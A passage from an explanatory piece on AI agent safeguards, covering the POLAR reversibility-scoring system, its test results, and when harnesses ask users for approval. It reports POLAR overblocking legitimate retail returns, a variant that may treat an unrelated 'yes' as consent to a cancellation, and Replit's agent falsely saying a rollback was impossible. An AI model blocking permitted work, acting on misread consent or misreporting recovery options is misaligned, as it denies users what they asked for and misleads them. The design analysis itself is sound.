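The survey is weak evidence of how many products offer undo, because it covers research and many of the works had no reason to discuss recovery. But the researchers made a special effort to find work on rollback, so the low count isn't due to a lack of searching.

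### Judging reversibility before an action runs

If software knew in advance which actions were irreversible, it could stop only those. Kang and colleagues built POLAR to do this for agents that handle customer service. Before the agent changes anything, POLAR looks for a way to reverse the change and gives it a score from 0 to 1. People write the rules for each tool, using five categories.

| Category | How POLAR scores it |
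|---|---|
| Another action exactly reverses it | The author's confidence in the rule |
| Another action reverses it under certain conditions | The same, but 0 if the conditions don't hold now |
| Another action compensates for it at a cost | Confidence, reduced by the loss |
| It permanently uses something up | 0 |
| It has an effect outside the system | 0 |

For example, if the author is 90% confident in a compensating action that loses 10% of the value, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. POLAR blocks anything below 0.80, so this action would narrowly pass. If reversing an action takes several steps, the weakest step determines the score.

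The second category improves on a fixed list of dangerous tools, because the same tool can be safe one day and unsafe another. Cancelling a hotel room may be free on Monday and cost the full price on Friday. POLAR can check the date if it is in the company's database, but it can't check whether a customer has already read an email. The rules can also be incomplete. If a tool cancels a booking and notifies the guest, but whoever wrote the rules recorded only the cancellation, POLAR may treat the whole action as reversible.

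Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models in simulated airline, retail and telecom work. It improved the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and type of work. It did worst in retail, where it blocked returns and exchanges because they had outside effects, even though customers often ask for them. One model's retail score fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

Even the improvements may not come from judging reversibility well. In a separate test on airline tasks, the researchers removed nearly all the rules that allowed changes, so POLAR blocked almost everything. The agent's score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Nobody labelled which blocked actions were harmful, so the study can't show how much harm POLAR prevented. It does show that reversibility is a poor basis for refusing actions outright, since whether an action can be undone doesn't indicate whether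 the user wants it.

### Which decisions to leave to a person

A good undo makes most questions to the user unnecessary. Harnesses should therefore ask only before actions that are both hard to reverse and potentially serious.

A person should therefore decide separately on large payments and payments to new recipients, on sending private information to someone who doesn't already have it, and on deleting the last independent copy of anything valuable. The same applies to actions that remove a safeguard, such as emptying the trash, deleting old backups or shortening a recovery period. These actions can make the next error permanent, so a harness should treat them as if they deleted the live data, even though they often look harmless because they leave that data untouched.

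"Separately" means that approval of a plan, or of an earlier, similar action, doesn't count. When one version of POLAR can't find a way to reverse an action, it searches the user's recent messages for a word of consent and goes ahead if it finds one. It could mistake a customer's "yes" to confirm their address for agreement to a cancellation. Kang and colleagues say they haven't validated this check.

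When the user's answer is final, the prompt should give them facts that could change it. In the bill example, the user would probably say yes to "Pay $500 to Northside Plumbing?", since they did ask for the payment. A better prompt would add "You paid this company $500 for the same invoice at 2:02 p.m. today". That could catch the error even if the user believes the bill is unpaid. The harness can get this fact from its own record of payments, which survives the restore.

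The prompt should also show the deadline for cancelling and whether a backup exists. These details should come from the bank or storage service because an agent can get them wrong, as Replit's agent did when it said that a rollback was impossible.

Often the most useful addition is a third choice besides yes and no. The user could schedule the payment for tomorrow morning, move the files to a recovery folder or save the message as a draft. This gives people a reasonable, less final option when they aren't sure.

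If nobody answers a request for approval, the harness should hold the action and let the agent continue with work that doesn't depend on it. Waiting can also cause problems, for example if a bill is due at midnight. A user who expects to be away could approve that one bill in advance, up to a fixed amount, and have the harness enforce the limit.
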